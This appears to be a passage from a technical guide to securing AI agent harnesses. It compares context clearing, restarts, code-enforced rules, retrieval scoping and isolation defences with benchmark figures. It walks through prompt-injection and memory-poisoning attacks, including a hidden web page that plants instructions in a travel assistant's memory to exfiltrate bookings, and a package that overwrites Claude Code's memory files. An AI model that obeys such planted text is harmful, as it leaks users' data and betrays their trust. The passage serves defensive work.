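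In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) at the programming-tools company JetBrains and the Technical University of Munich ran a much larger comparison. They tested three versions of a coding agent on 500 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. One kept its full history, another replaced tool outputs older than ten turns with placeholders, and the third kept the last ten turns and periodically summarised everything before them.

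| Model | Solved: full history | Placeholders | Summaries | Cost per issue: full history | Placeholders | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
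| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Placeholders cut the cost by more than half in four of the five setups and were the cheapest option in four. Summaries saved slightly less, partly because writing them accounted for up to 7% of the cost. They also made some runs longer. With Qwen3-Coder, the agent took 15% more turns with summaries than with its full history, perhaps because the summaries hid signs of failure that would otherwise have made it stop.

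Most of the differences in success are within the margin of error, which is about four percentage points for each figure. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, which solved significantly fewer issues when it used placeholders and even fewer when it used summaries. The paper's conclusion that both methods save money without significantly reducing performance is therefore too broad.

Placeholders also require tuning how many turns of output to keep. When Lindenbauer and colleagues moved the method to the OpenHands harness, the agent did much worse with only ten turns kept. It performed as well as with summaries again only when they kept 58. They suggest that OpenHands needs to keep more turns because it leaves failed attempts in the history.

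Tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in the coding agent tested, so placeholders may save less in agents whose tools return short answers. Placeholders also only slow the growth of the context, because the agent's calls and reasoning continue to accumulate. In a test on 50 issues, using placeholders first and summarising only much later cost 7% less than placeholders alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

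### What clearing does for security

Clearing a ticket also deletes any injection in it, but only after the agent has read it. Under Anthropic's default settings, the ticket stays until the context passes 100,000 tokens and three newer results have arrived. By then, the agent may have obeyed the injection or repeated it in its own replies, which clearing doesn't remove.

Clearing old content could do more against an injection that can't work until later in the task. In the earlier example, where the agent has a 1% chance of obeying the injection at each step, removing the text after four steps would lower the risk over 50 steps from 39% to 4%. The real benefit is probably much smaller, because the steps aren't independent.

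The benefit for private data is clearer. Jia and colleagues' malicious tool copied whatever conversation was in the agent's context, and an agent can't directly copy a log that has been cleared. But the agent may be able to open the log again. The customer's details may also remain in the agent's replies or in the inputs of its earlier tool calls, which are kept by default.

### Starting again from notes

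A harness can also end the session and start a new one with an empty history. The agent first writes down what the next session will need. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files for these notes, which the agent can read and edit across sessions. For long software projects, the first session should create a progress log, a checklist of features and a reference to any startup script. Each later session starts by reading these files and ends by updating the log. The agent should mark a feature as complete only after testing it end to end, because the next session will rely on the log.

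In the research example, one session read four of the eight documents and saved about 3,000 tokens of notes. A second session with those notes read only the other four documents, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens. Without the notes, it read all eight and peaked at 333,977. The second session finished the task either way, but the example doesn't compare the quality of the answers.

A fresh session shortens the context more than clearing does. If the support agent restarted with its system prompt, its tool definitions and 3,000 tokens of notes, the system prompt would make up 10% of the context instead of 1%. Raw logs, tickets and web pages would be gone, along with any injections in them. The engineer's instruction about the servers would also be gone, unless the notes included it. Notes, like summaries, can leave out a rule, so the harness itself should copy the user's standing instructions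 into the new session.

Restarting can also become unnecessary as models improve. Anthropic added resets to one harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early near its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites this as an example of how a harness built around a model's weakness can become outdated when a newer model arrives.

### Poisoned memory

An ordinary injection usually stops working when the session ends, as Faizan explains in *Beyond Prompt Injection*. But if it gets into the agent's notes, it can return in every later session. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

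In 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on a travel assistant built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. The assistant could book trips and read websites. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and the software added the summary to the system instructions for later sessions.

The attack began when the user gave the assistant a link to a malicious page. Hidden text on the page contained forged markers that made the transcript appear to end, followed by instructions for the summarising model. The model copied those instructions into the summary under an invented heading. The user saw nothing unusual, because the hidden text targeted the summary and not the reply. Days later, the assistant booked a trip for the user, then sent the details to the attacker by opening a web address that contained them.

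Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 left Amazon's optional protections off and did not report a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Amazon replied that its filter for prompt attacks provides effective protection.

The summarising model read the raw web page, so a harness that cleared the page before summarising would have stopped this version of the attack. Lindenbauer's combined method instead gives the summariser the uncleared history, which may produce a better summary but also exposes the summariser to any old injections in it.

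Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code through a software package. When the user let the agent install it, the package's setup script overwrote the memory files for every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, and the poisoned agent then recommended storing a secret access key directly in shared source code. The script had permission to run programs on the user's computer, so an attacker could have done other damage without the agent, but poisoning the memory also let them influence the agent's advice in later sessions. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt.

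Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported finding 50 prompts written to do this, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it didn't measure how often they worked.

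A customer might be able to poison a support agent's memory just by talking to it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries. On three small or older models, MINJA planted its records more than 95% of the time, and the full attack worked more than 70% of the time. A later paper pointed out that the tests used idealised conditions, so these rates may not apply to systems in real use.

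### Treating notes as untrusted content

An agent's notes may repeat an outsider's text, yet they can look trustworthy because the agent wrote them. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as passwords and running code. In *Memory security best practices*, Zep, a company that sells memory software, recommends framing retrieved memories as data and warns that moving them to a differently named message type doesn't make them safe.

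The harness should therefore load the support agent's notes as tool output, never as part of the system prompt, and take the operator's rules from a file that the agent can't edit. The engineer's instructions would lose authority if they were kept only in untrusted notes, so the harness can copy them directly from the engineer's messages into a separate store. Giving notes a low rank in the instruction hierarchy makes the model less likely to obey a poisoned note, but it may still do so.

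The security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. Phrases such as "from now on" would raise the score, and the software would ask the user about a memory that contradicts an existing one. TechRadar notes that an agent would still trust any false memory that passed these checks.

### Checking a rule in code

Clearing, restarting and labelling notes all leave the final decision to the model. For some rules, the harness can decide instead. It runs every tool, so it can check each call beforehand and block any that breaks a rule.

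Suppose the operator wants the support agent never to send mail outside the company, whose addresses all end in @example.com. When the model requests an email, the harness does the following:

1. It collects every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields.
2. It takes the part of each address after the @ sign and converts it to lower case.
3. It compares each result with a list of approved domains, which here contains only example.com.
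4. If every address matches exactly, it sends the email. Otherwise, it sends nothing and returns an error that names the rule.

This check works the same way at step 300 as at step 3, whether the model forgot the rule, a summary left it out or an injection contained an instruction to ignore it. If the harness in Chen's compaction experiment had applied the study's own test for violations before sending each email, it would have blocked every email that the test counted as a violation.

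The comparison has to be exact. A check that accepts any address ending in "example.com" would also let through mail to notexample.com. OSV's *Claude SDK for TypeScript* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a similar mistake in Anthropic's code. The software was meant to confine the memory tool to one directory, but it checked only that a file's path began with the directory's name. A neighbouring directory whose name began the same way passed the check, so an injected instruction could have led the model there.

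When a check can't classify an action, stopping is safer than continuing. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code asks the user to approve any command that doesn't match its rules.

The email check also differs from the support agent's actual rule, which forbids sending customer data outside the company. The check blocks even harmless messages to outsiders, though the harness could send those to a person for approval. It also misses data that leaves through a web address or a public code change, so the operator needs a check on every tool that can send something out. Even then, an approved address may belong to a mailing list with outside members.

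### A robot with its safety limit outside the conversation

In *SAFEHARNESS*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of having the harness enforce a rule that was already in the prompt. Language models controlled a robot arm that had to move objects without touching an obstacle. In the simulated tests, a collision was counted if the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. Without the harness, agents often restated the rule and then hit the obstacle.

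SafeHarness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation. The model proposes a route as a series of points. If the route would take the gripper within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it, a program rejects the route and the model has to plan another. The program repeats the check before each part of the movement. A second component chooses how to grasp or release an object when the obstacle is nearby.

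The table gives results for 32 tasks, each run ten times. The agents without SafeHarness already had a library of movement skills.

| Model | Harness | Task completed | No collision | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | Skills only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | SafeHarness | 78.8% | 86.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Skills only | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Route planning and check only | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
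| GPT-6 Astra | SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

Without SafeHarness, the newer model collided more often than the older one, so a better model didn't make the written rule more effective. In 40 trials on a real robot with GPT-5.5, SafeHarness raised the share of trials without a collision from 45% to 82.5%.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the check, because SafeHarness also gives the model new planning tools, and none of the tests included those tools without the check. Xu and colleagues argue that a rule in the prompt has less effect as the conversation fills with images and tool results, but they didn't vary the length of the conversation. Their own diagnosis is that the agents never made the rule part of their plans. The results therefore support putting rules in the harness, but they don't show that the agents had forgotten the rule.

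The paper's comparison with an older system, AEGIS, comes closer to isolating the effect of a check. AEGIS adds a safety filter to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%, and overall task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. But on two-stage tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the filter blocking dangerous movements without being able to propose better ones. An office agent can have the same problem, which is why the email check returns an error that the model can respond to.

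SafeHarness still had collisions in about 8% of runs with GPT-6 Astra. Its route check relies on approximate measurements of the scene and covers only some of the ways a movement can fail. An email address is easier to check because the harness has the exact text.

### Which rules fit in code

A rule can be enforced in code if a program can use the requested action and the harness's records to decide whether the action is allowed. The table applies this test to some rules the support agent might have.

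| Rule | What the harness can check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send no mail outside the company | The domain of every recipient | A list that forwards mail to outsiders |
| Record every change in the ticket | Whether each change has an entry | An entry that is wrong or useless |
| Don't restart the servers without asking | The command and the engineer's approval | A script that restarts them indirectly |
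| Spend no more than $100 | The price and the total so far | A charge that appears later |
| Give a contractor only what the job requires | Known account numbers and file types | Whether the contractor needs a particular detail |
| Be tactful with upset customers | Banned words | Almost everything that matters |

The ticket rule shows that code can enforce requirements as well as prohibitions. The harness detects every file the agent changes, so it can keep the task open until each change has an entry. The model then doesn't have to notice a missing entry itself.

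The last two rules depend on judgement. A program can search an email for account numbers, but it will miss a customer described in ordinary words. Li and Xu's detector missed more than half of even the direct identifiers. A second model could judge whether an email is tactful or shares too much. It would catch some mistakes, but it could also misjudge the email or obey an injection quoted in it.

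Rules that require judgement therefore have to stay in the prompt, where reminders may help the model keep following them. The prompt should also mention the rules the harness enforces, so that the agent doesn't waste steps on actions the harness will block.

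## Limiting what enters the context and isolating untrusted text

Clearing old tool output removes text only after the model has read it. A harness can also use retrieval scoping to limit which documents, tools and passages may enter the context for a task. If the task needs text that an outsider could have written, the harness can give that text to a separate model that cannot take actions.

### Checking permissions before the search

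Suppose the engineer asks the support agent about failed payments and may read only 1,000 of the company's 10,000 documents. The harness could search all of them, take the 20 best matches and then remove the ones the engineer may not read. If the permitted documents are spread evenly through the results, only two of the 20 will remain, even if dozens of other relevant documents the engineer may read ranked lower. If the harness filters before the search, it searches only the 1,000 permitted documents, and the engineer can use all 20 results.

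Filtering after the search also puts privacy at risk, because the search software has already fetched the forbidden documents and their text may end up in a log or in the input of another model that ranks the results. Even a message that three results are hidden can reveal that a secret project exists. The weakest option is to load the forbidden documents and tell the model not to reveal them, because the model may break that rule.

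Neither order helps if the filter checks the wrong account's permissions. A company may give its agent an account with broad access so that it can serve every employee. If the search checks that account's permissions, every document passes, and any employee can ask the agent for records they couldn't open themselves. An injected instruction can also make the agent retrieve those records. The harness should instead pass the requester's identity to the search and load only documents that both the requester and the agent may read.

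Even correct permissions are often too broad for the task. In the earlier example, an engineer may be allowed to read all 500 customer records, but the question concerns only one. The harness therefore needs a second limit based on the task, such as filtering records by account number.

Permissions can also limit who receives what the agent writes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a list of permitted readers to each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a log, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a ticket, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The harness blocks a message unless all its recipients are on the list for the data it contains. The support agent could then show log lines to the engineer but couldn't paste them into a ticket that the customer can read.

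None of these checks stops an injection, because the engineer usually has permission to read the ticket that contains it.

### Loading only the tools a task needs

Each tool definition takes up tokens and gives an attacker another possible action. The AgentDojo benchmark includes a defence called the tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside content, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and removes any tools the task doesn't seem to need. An injection in a ticket or web page therefore can't influence which tools are removed.

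Wen and colleagues tested the filter on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 8.3%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 63.5% to 61.5%. Costa's team counted successful injections against GPT-4o, excluding cases it thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Environment | Successful injections, no defence | With the tool filter |
|---|---:|---:|
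| Office | 33 | 4 |
| Travel | 11 | 0 |
| Banking | 48 | 10 |
| Messaging | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 152 | 20 |

The filter restricts which tools the agent can call but not what the agent does with them, so it can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task also needs. For example, an agent needs a payment tool to pay a bill, and an attacker can use the same tool to send money elsewhere. This may be why the filter did worst in banking.

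It also works poorly when the agent learns which tools it needs only after starting work. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, nobody can choose the right tools without reading the list. A strict filter will then remove a tool the agent needs, and a cautious one will keep nearly every tool. A harness could let the agent request another tool later, but it should ask the user before adding a powerful one, because an injection could have prompted the request.

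In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a GPT-4o-mini agent with the filter used 77% as many input tokens as an undefended agent and took 84% as long. They attribute the time saved to tasks that ended early because the defence had blocked something, so these reductions don't necessarily mean the agent is more efficient.

A filter that chooses tools by their descriptions may let a malicious one through, because the wording that led agents to choose Jia and colleagues' context-stealing tools might also lead the filter to keep them. So the operator still has to decide which suppliers to trust.

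### Selecting relevant passages

A document that the user is allowed to read and the task requires can still contain a lot of irrelevant text. Phan and colleagues designed a filter, MINE, that keeps only the passages most relevant to the user's question. This also removes injected instructions that have little to do with the question, such as a request to write a shoe advertisement when the user asked about architecture, even though MINE doesn't check for attacks.

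MINE first splits the text into sentences, merging short ones until each piece, or span, has at least 50 characters. A small model turns the question and each span into a vector of length one, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. MINE then looks for the set of spans with the highest score:

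−½·ln(1 − *r*²) − 0.4·*V*

Here *r* is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and *V* is the variance, the average squared distance of the spans from that average. The first term estimates mutual information, which measures how much the spans and the question reveal about each other, under a simplifying statistical assumption. The formula gives higher values to spans that are close to the question and lower values to sets whose members are far apart.

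For example, two sentences that each have a similarity of 0.8 to the question might together have *r* = 0.83 and *V* = 0.07, for a score of 0.56. Adding an injected sentence on another subject could change these to *r* = 0.76 and *V* = 0.50 and lower the score to 0.23, so the method would choose the set without the injection.

A text with 100 spans has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, too many for MINE to try. Instead, it gives every span an equal weight, then adjusts the weights in 20 small steps, each in the direction that raises the score. It keeps the spans with the highest weights and puts the most relevant first. In the experiments, it kept five spans for short texts and 40 for long ones. MINE prompts the model to answer using only this evidence.

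On short texts with Llama 3.1 70B, the averages over five kinds of attack were as follows.

| Method | Attack success rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| No defence | 70.5% | 39.4% |
| The five spans most similar to the question | 7.6% | 84.3% |
| MINE | 0.55% | 91.9% |

Most of the protection comes from ranking passages by relevance, which many retrieval systems already do. Penalising variance helps stop the attacks that remain. When Phan and colleagues removed the penalty in a test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack success rate rose from 0.46% to 11.96%. When there was no attack, the filter only slightly reduced the share of questions Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly, from 92.5% to 92.2%.

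MINE also worked on the long texts that weakened the guard prompts, with average attack success rates between 0.4% and 1.6% on the three models tested. But the team's adaptive attack, which used two disguised injections, succeeded much more often, 4.8% of the time in short texts and 23.2% in long ones. Keeping 40 spans instead of five may have made it easier for the disguised instructions to get through. Accuracy on long texts also fell to 65%.

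### Why logs and code are harder to filter

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that MINE's splitting method assumes ordinary prose. Code, tables and JSON may have no full stops, so a single span can contain both an injection and information the agent needs. For a test on tool outputs, the team had to split JSON at commas, keep far more of the spans and leave them in their original order. With these changes, MINE reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 70B from 96.5% to 2.1%, but the share of usable agent responses also fell, from 98.8% to 90.2%.

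These tests didn't cover logs. A payment log may contain thousands of routine entries and one line about an expired certificate. The routine entries resemble each other, and many contain the word "payment". The line about the certificate may share no words with the engineer's question, so a filter that favours similar, relevant spans might discard the cause of the fault. Selecting log entries by account number, time and severity is probably safer, and ordinary code can do it without judging meaning.

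Filtering code by similarity can miss connections the code depends on. A payment function may call a rounding function in another file that never mentions payments. Deleting individual lines can also make the remaining code misleading, for instance if the filter removes a condition and keeps the action it controls. A harness could instead load whole functions and follow the calls between them.

### Removing instructions from the text

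Geng and colleagues designed PISanitizer to remove injected instructions from text before the main model reads it. PISanitizer gives the text to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and prompts it to do whatever the text says. The small model generates one token, and PISanitizer measures how strongly that token attends to each part of the text. The model tends to attend strongly to any instructions in the text.

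The software averages the attention across the heads in each layer and takes the highest layer's value for each token. It smooths these values, groups nearby peaks, and deletes the group with the strongest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times in case there are several injections. The small model has no tools, so following an injected instruction at this stage does no harm. Attackers face a trade-off because instructions that models follow more readily also tend to be easier to detect.

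Without a defence, a combination of common attack tricks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B between 27% and 97% of the time, depending on which of six long-text tasks it was doing. PISanitizer reduced the rate to at most 1%. In the code-completion task, the same attack worked on GPT-5 in 68% of tests without the defence and in none with it. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds. On one of the question-answering tasks, Geng's team tried six attacks designed to evade the method, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time.

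PISanitizer doesn't depend on sentences or relevance, so it suits code better than MINE does. But it addresses only injections, because it leaves irrelevant text and private data in place. MINE also shortens the context, which could help the model follow its rules and limit how much data an attacker could steal.

PISanitizer can't distinguish malicious instructions from harmless ones. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, it lowered the share of tasks completed from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues traced 13 failures to it, 11 of which involved harmless instructions that the task needed, such as an instruction on a bill to pay a certain account. It might also delete the steps for fixing an error from a web page that the support agent had looked up.

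Conversely, an attack may contain no instruction. A web page might falsely state that a malicious package is the best one for reading HTML, and the agent might then install it. PISanitizer would have no command to find, and MINE might rank the sentence highly because it directly answers the question.

### Letting another model read the text

Filters can miss an injection, so the harness can keep outside text away from the model that acts. In AgentSys, a defence proposed by Wen and colleagues, the main agent must specify what information to retrieve before it opens anything. For a ticket, the support agent might list an account number, the time of the failure and an error code. The harness then fetches the ticket and gives it to a separate worker model, which has no access to the main conversation or the user's request. The worker fills in the fields, and only those fields enter the main agent's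 context.

The worker may need to call other tools to find an answer. If a call could change something or send a message, another model first checks it against the user's request and the list of earlier calls. This checker never sees the outside text, so an injection can't reach it directly. If the checker rejects the call, the harness has a model strip the outside text of anything that looks like an instruction, then restarts the worker's task, up to a fixed number of times.

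The table shows AgentDojo results for six models.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | With AgentSys | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | With AgentSys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% | 0.8% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 2.5% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.8% | 0.3% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.8% | 1.2% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 4.1% | 74.5% | 72.7% |
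| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.1% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 26.4% |

On GPT-4o-mini, isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.2%, while the checker and the cleaning step together reduced it only to 8.6% without isolation. But isolation alone made the agent less useful, with 56.1% of tasks completed.

Keeping raw text out of the main context may also help with long tasks. Tasks that needed more than three tool calls contributed 24.6 points to the GPT-4o-mini agent's completion score with AgentSys and 19.1 without it. Shorter tasks contributed 39.8 points with AgentSys and 44.5 without it. The undefended agent's two figures add up to its overall score, so the gap between them also depends on how many tasks of each length the benchmark contains. The paper nevertheless describes this gap as a 57% decline on longer tasks.

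The newest model in the table, GPT-5.1, benefited least. AgentSys lowered its attack success rate by 3.5 points, but also lowered its task completion rate by 10 points. The drop in completed tasks affects every user, even when there is no attack to protect against. An operator might still accept this trade-off for an agent that can move money or read medical records, but probably not for one that summarises public documents. AgentSys also used about four times as many tokens in total on GPT-4o-mini, even though the main context was shorter.

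The fields themselves can carry an attack. A field for a customer's name accepts text, so a worker could return "Alice" followed by an instruction. AgentSys also checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, not that it contains exactly the requested fields. When Wen and colleagues tested an injection that told the worker to add a field with the attacker's message, the attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. Attacks that another model automatically refined succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% of the time in banking.

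A stricter harness would reject unexpected fields and, where possible, use types that can't contain a message. It can require an account number to have eight digits and match an existing customer, and an error code to be on a known list. An attacker could still make the worker return the wrong account number, but couldn't use that field to give the agent a new task.

### Tracking where information came from

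CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading even more strictly. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the values the plan needs from outside text. The harness carries out the plan and checks each action against security policies. An injection can change a value, such as a date, but can't add a step to the plan.

When Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of tasks when not under attack, less than half as many as the undefended agent. It also used more than seven times as many tokens. Wen and colleagues developed a competing defence, and they tested CaMeL with a small model that may be poor at planning a whole task in advance, so the results may understate what CaMeL could do with a better model.

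Costa and colleagues take a more flexible approach called information-flow control. The harness labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted. Before an important action, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it.

In its simplest form, this approach makes an agent nearly useless, because reading one web page makes the whole context untrusted and blocks every important action afterwards. Costa's system, FIDES, avoids this by storing untrusted text outside the context and showing the model only a name for it, such as "email_1.body". The model can pass that name to a tool without reading the text, for example to forward an email to a colleague. This is allowed because the user's request determined both the action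 and the recipient.

Sometimes the agent has to know what the text says before it can continue. FIDES can then query an isolated model and restrict the form of its answer. For example, if the user asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the isolated model first returns only a yes or no for whether the email requests a meeting. An attacker who controls the email can influence that answer, but one bit can't hold a new instruction. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting details into a second stored value, which goes to the calendar tool without passing through the main model. Costa and colleagues didn't include these restricted answers in their published tests because they found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

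The table compares FIDES with an ordinary agent, both using GPT-4o. Completion rates are simple averages of the four AgentDojo environments, without attacks.

| Agent | Label checks | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Off | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary | On | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, but it completes 34 points fewer than an agent with no checks. A better model reduces the loss. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

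The zeros depend on correct labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. In a real company, someone has to identify the fields that outsiders can write to, such as the browser name in a server log. The zeros also exclude attacks that only changed the agent's text. An email can still trick the isolated model into writing an empty or misleading summary, which the agent then sends to the right person.

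The confidentiality guarantee is also limited. It stops an agent from directly copying a secret into a message, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something from its choices. For example, if the agent opens a fraud report only for customers with declined payments, an observer who sees it open one could infer that the customer had a payment declined.

### Tasks that require acting on what the agent reads

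The main objection to isolation is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user may ask a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a README file, or an assistant to pay the invoice in an email. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 couldn't support such tasks, at least without a person's help. They count CaMeL among the 34 and FIDES among the seven that can. They also argue that existing benchmarks make strict defences look more useful than they are, because most of their tasks can be planned from the user's request alone.

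Their own benchmark, AgentPI, covers five ways in which a task can depend on what the agent reads, each with a matching attack.

| What the agent must do | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Choose the next tool | Makes it choose a different one |
| Copy a value into a tool call | Changes the value, such as an account number |
| Decide between two courses of action | Supplies a false fact |
| Calculate or compare something | Corrupts the reasoning |
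| Follow instructions in a file | Adds a harmful instruction to the file |

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the two strongest defences stopped nearly all attacks that switched tools or added an instruction to a file. They stopped far fewer attacks that changed a value, a fact or a calculation, because the resulting action looked legitimate. One of the two, Progent, checks each action against a policy. Agents using it completed fewer than 30% of the tasks when there was no attack. The tests didn't include AgentSys, CaMeL or FIDES, so they don't show how isolation would perform.

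Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as ones in which the right actions depend on what the agent finds. Most of these are in banking and messaging. Many of FIDES's failures in banking came from requests to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The checks worked as intended, since reading the file made the context untrusted, but the agent didn't complete the user's task. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces AgentLure, a benchmark with 40 more such tasks, whose requests deliberately leave out details that the agent has to look up.

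The objection is strongest for open-ended instructions and weaker when the operator can list the acceptable actions in advance. Suppose the support agent has to sort tickets into payment failures, refund requests and everything else. If an isolated model reads each ticket and can return only one of those three labels, the most an attacker can do is get a ticket mislabeled. That is acceptable if a wrong label only delays a reply. But if the label "refund request" automatically sends money, an attacker can get paid just by getting a ticket that label.

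A README file can't be reduced to a few labels because the agent needs its actual commands, so isolation has to limit what the agent can do instead of what it reads. The harness can run the commands on a temporary machine that holds no customer data or passwords and can reach only approved websites. The agent would still obey a malicious instruction in the file, but it would have little to steal and few ways to send it. For a payment, the harness can show the user the recipient and amount from the invoice and ask for approval. The user can catch a changed account number only by comparing it with a trusted record, and may stop checking after approving hundreds of correct payments.

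### Reducing the support agent to 20,000 tokens

The harness can apply these defences together to the support agent's 150,000-token context. If the engineer agrees to start with one customer's ticket, the harness can make the following cuts.

| Part of the context | Before | After | What the harness loads | Which harm the cut reduces |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| System prompt | 1,500 | 1,500 | All of it | None |
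| Tool definitions | 10,000 | 2,000 | Tools for reading logs and code and updating the ticket | Fading rules; also leaks and injections, if a removed tool could send data out |
| Tickets | 8,000 | 1,000 | One customer's ticket | All three |
| Logs | 40,000 | 4,000 | That account's entries around the time of the failure | All three |
| Repository files | 50,000 | 10,000 | The payment code and the functions it calls | All three |
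| Web pages | 15,000 | 1,500 | Passages about the error message | Fading rules and injections |
| Earlier conversation | 25,500 | 0 | Nothing, because a new session begins | All three |
| Total | 150,000 | 20,000 | | |

The table leaves out the engineer's request and the standing instructions that the harness copies into the new session, which together would add perhaps a hundred tokens.

The system prompt now makes up 7.5% of the context instead of 1%. In the toy model of attention, the rules' share of the weight would rise from 17% to 62%.

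Text from sources that outsiders can write to falls from 113,000 tokens to 16,500. Its share of the context rises from 75% to 83% because the harness cut the safe material by a larger proportion. The smaller amount matters more for exposure than the larger share, but the benefit disappears if an attacker wrote the one ticket the engineer asked about.

The parts of the context that contain private data shrink from 123,500 tokens to 15,000, so a malicious tool that copied the whole context would get about an eighth as much. The permission check is still necessary, because without it the agent could load the other records again.

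Isolation can remove much of the remaining outside text. A worker model can read the ticket and return only the account number, the time and an error code. Ordinary code, without a model, can extract the times and status codes from the log and drop free-text fields such as usernames and browser names. The web text is harder to remove because the agent may need the page's explanation of the error. An isolated model could summarise the page, but the summary might repeat an injection, so the harness should still treat the summary as untrusted.

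The agent still has to read the 10,000 tokens of code directly, since it can't repair code it hasn't seen. If outside contributors wrote some of that code, the remaining protection has to come from restricting the agent's tools. With no email or web tool loaded, the agent has fewer ways to send data out if it follows an injection in a code comment, but it could still put private data into the ticket. The harness can check ticket updates before posting them, as it checks email addresses.

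### When the harness leaves out a needed file

If the fault is in the rounding function but the harness loads only the main payment file, the agent can't find the cause. Instead of reporting that something is missing, it may confidently blame code it can see, much as distractors misled some models in Chroma's tests. In this case the larger context would have been better, even though the agent would have followed its rules less reliably and been more exposed to prompt injection and data leaks.

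The risk of missing a needed file grows with the number of files a task requires. If a repair needs five files and the search has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, it will find all five only 77% of the time. Loading only one customer's ticket can also hide a pattern that five tickets might show, such as every failed payment using the same bank.

A missing detail can also lead to a leak, as it did in Cheong and colleagues' web-form tests. The harness should therefore give the agent a limited way to request more information. It can include a list of file names, which uses far fewer tokens than the files themselves, and let the agent request one file at a time. Each request goes through the same permission check as the first search. If the agent finds a call to a rounding function that it hasn't seen, it can load that function in one more step, without loading the other 40,000 tokens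 of code.
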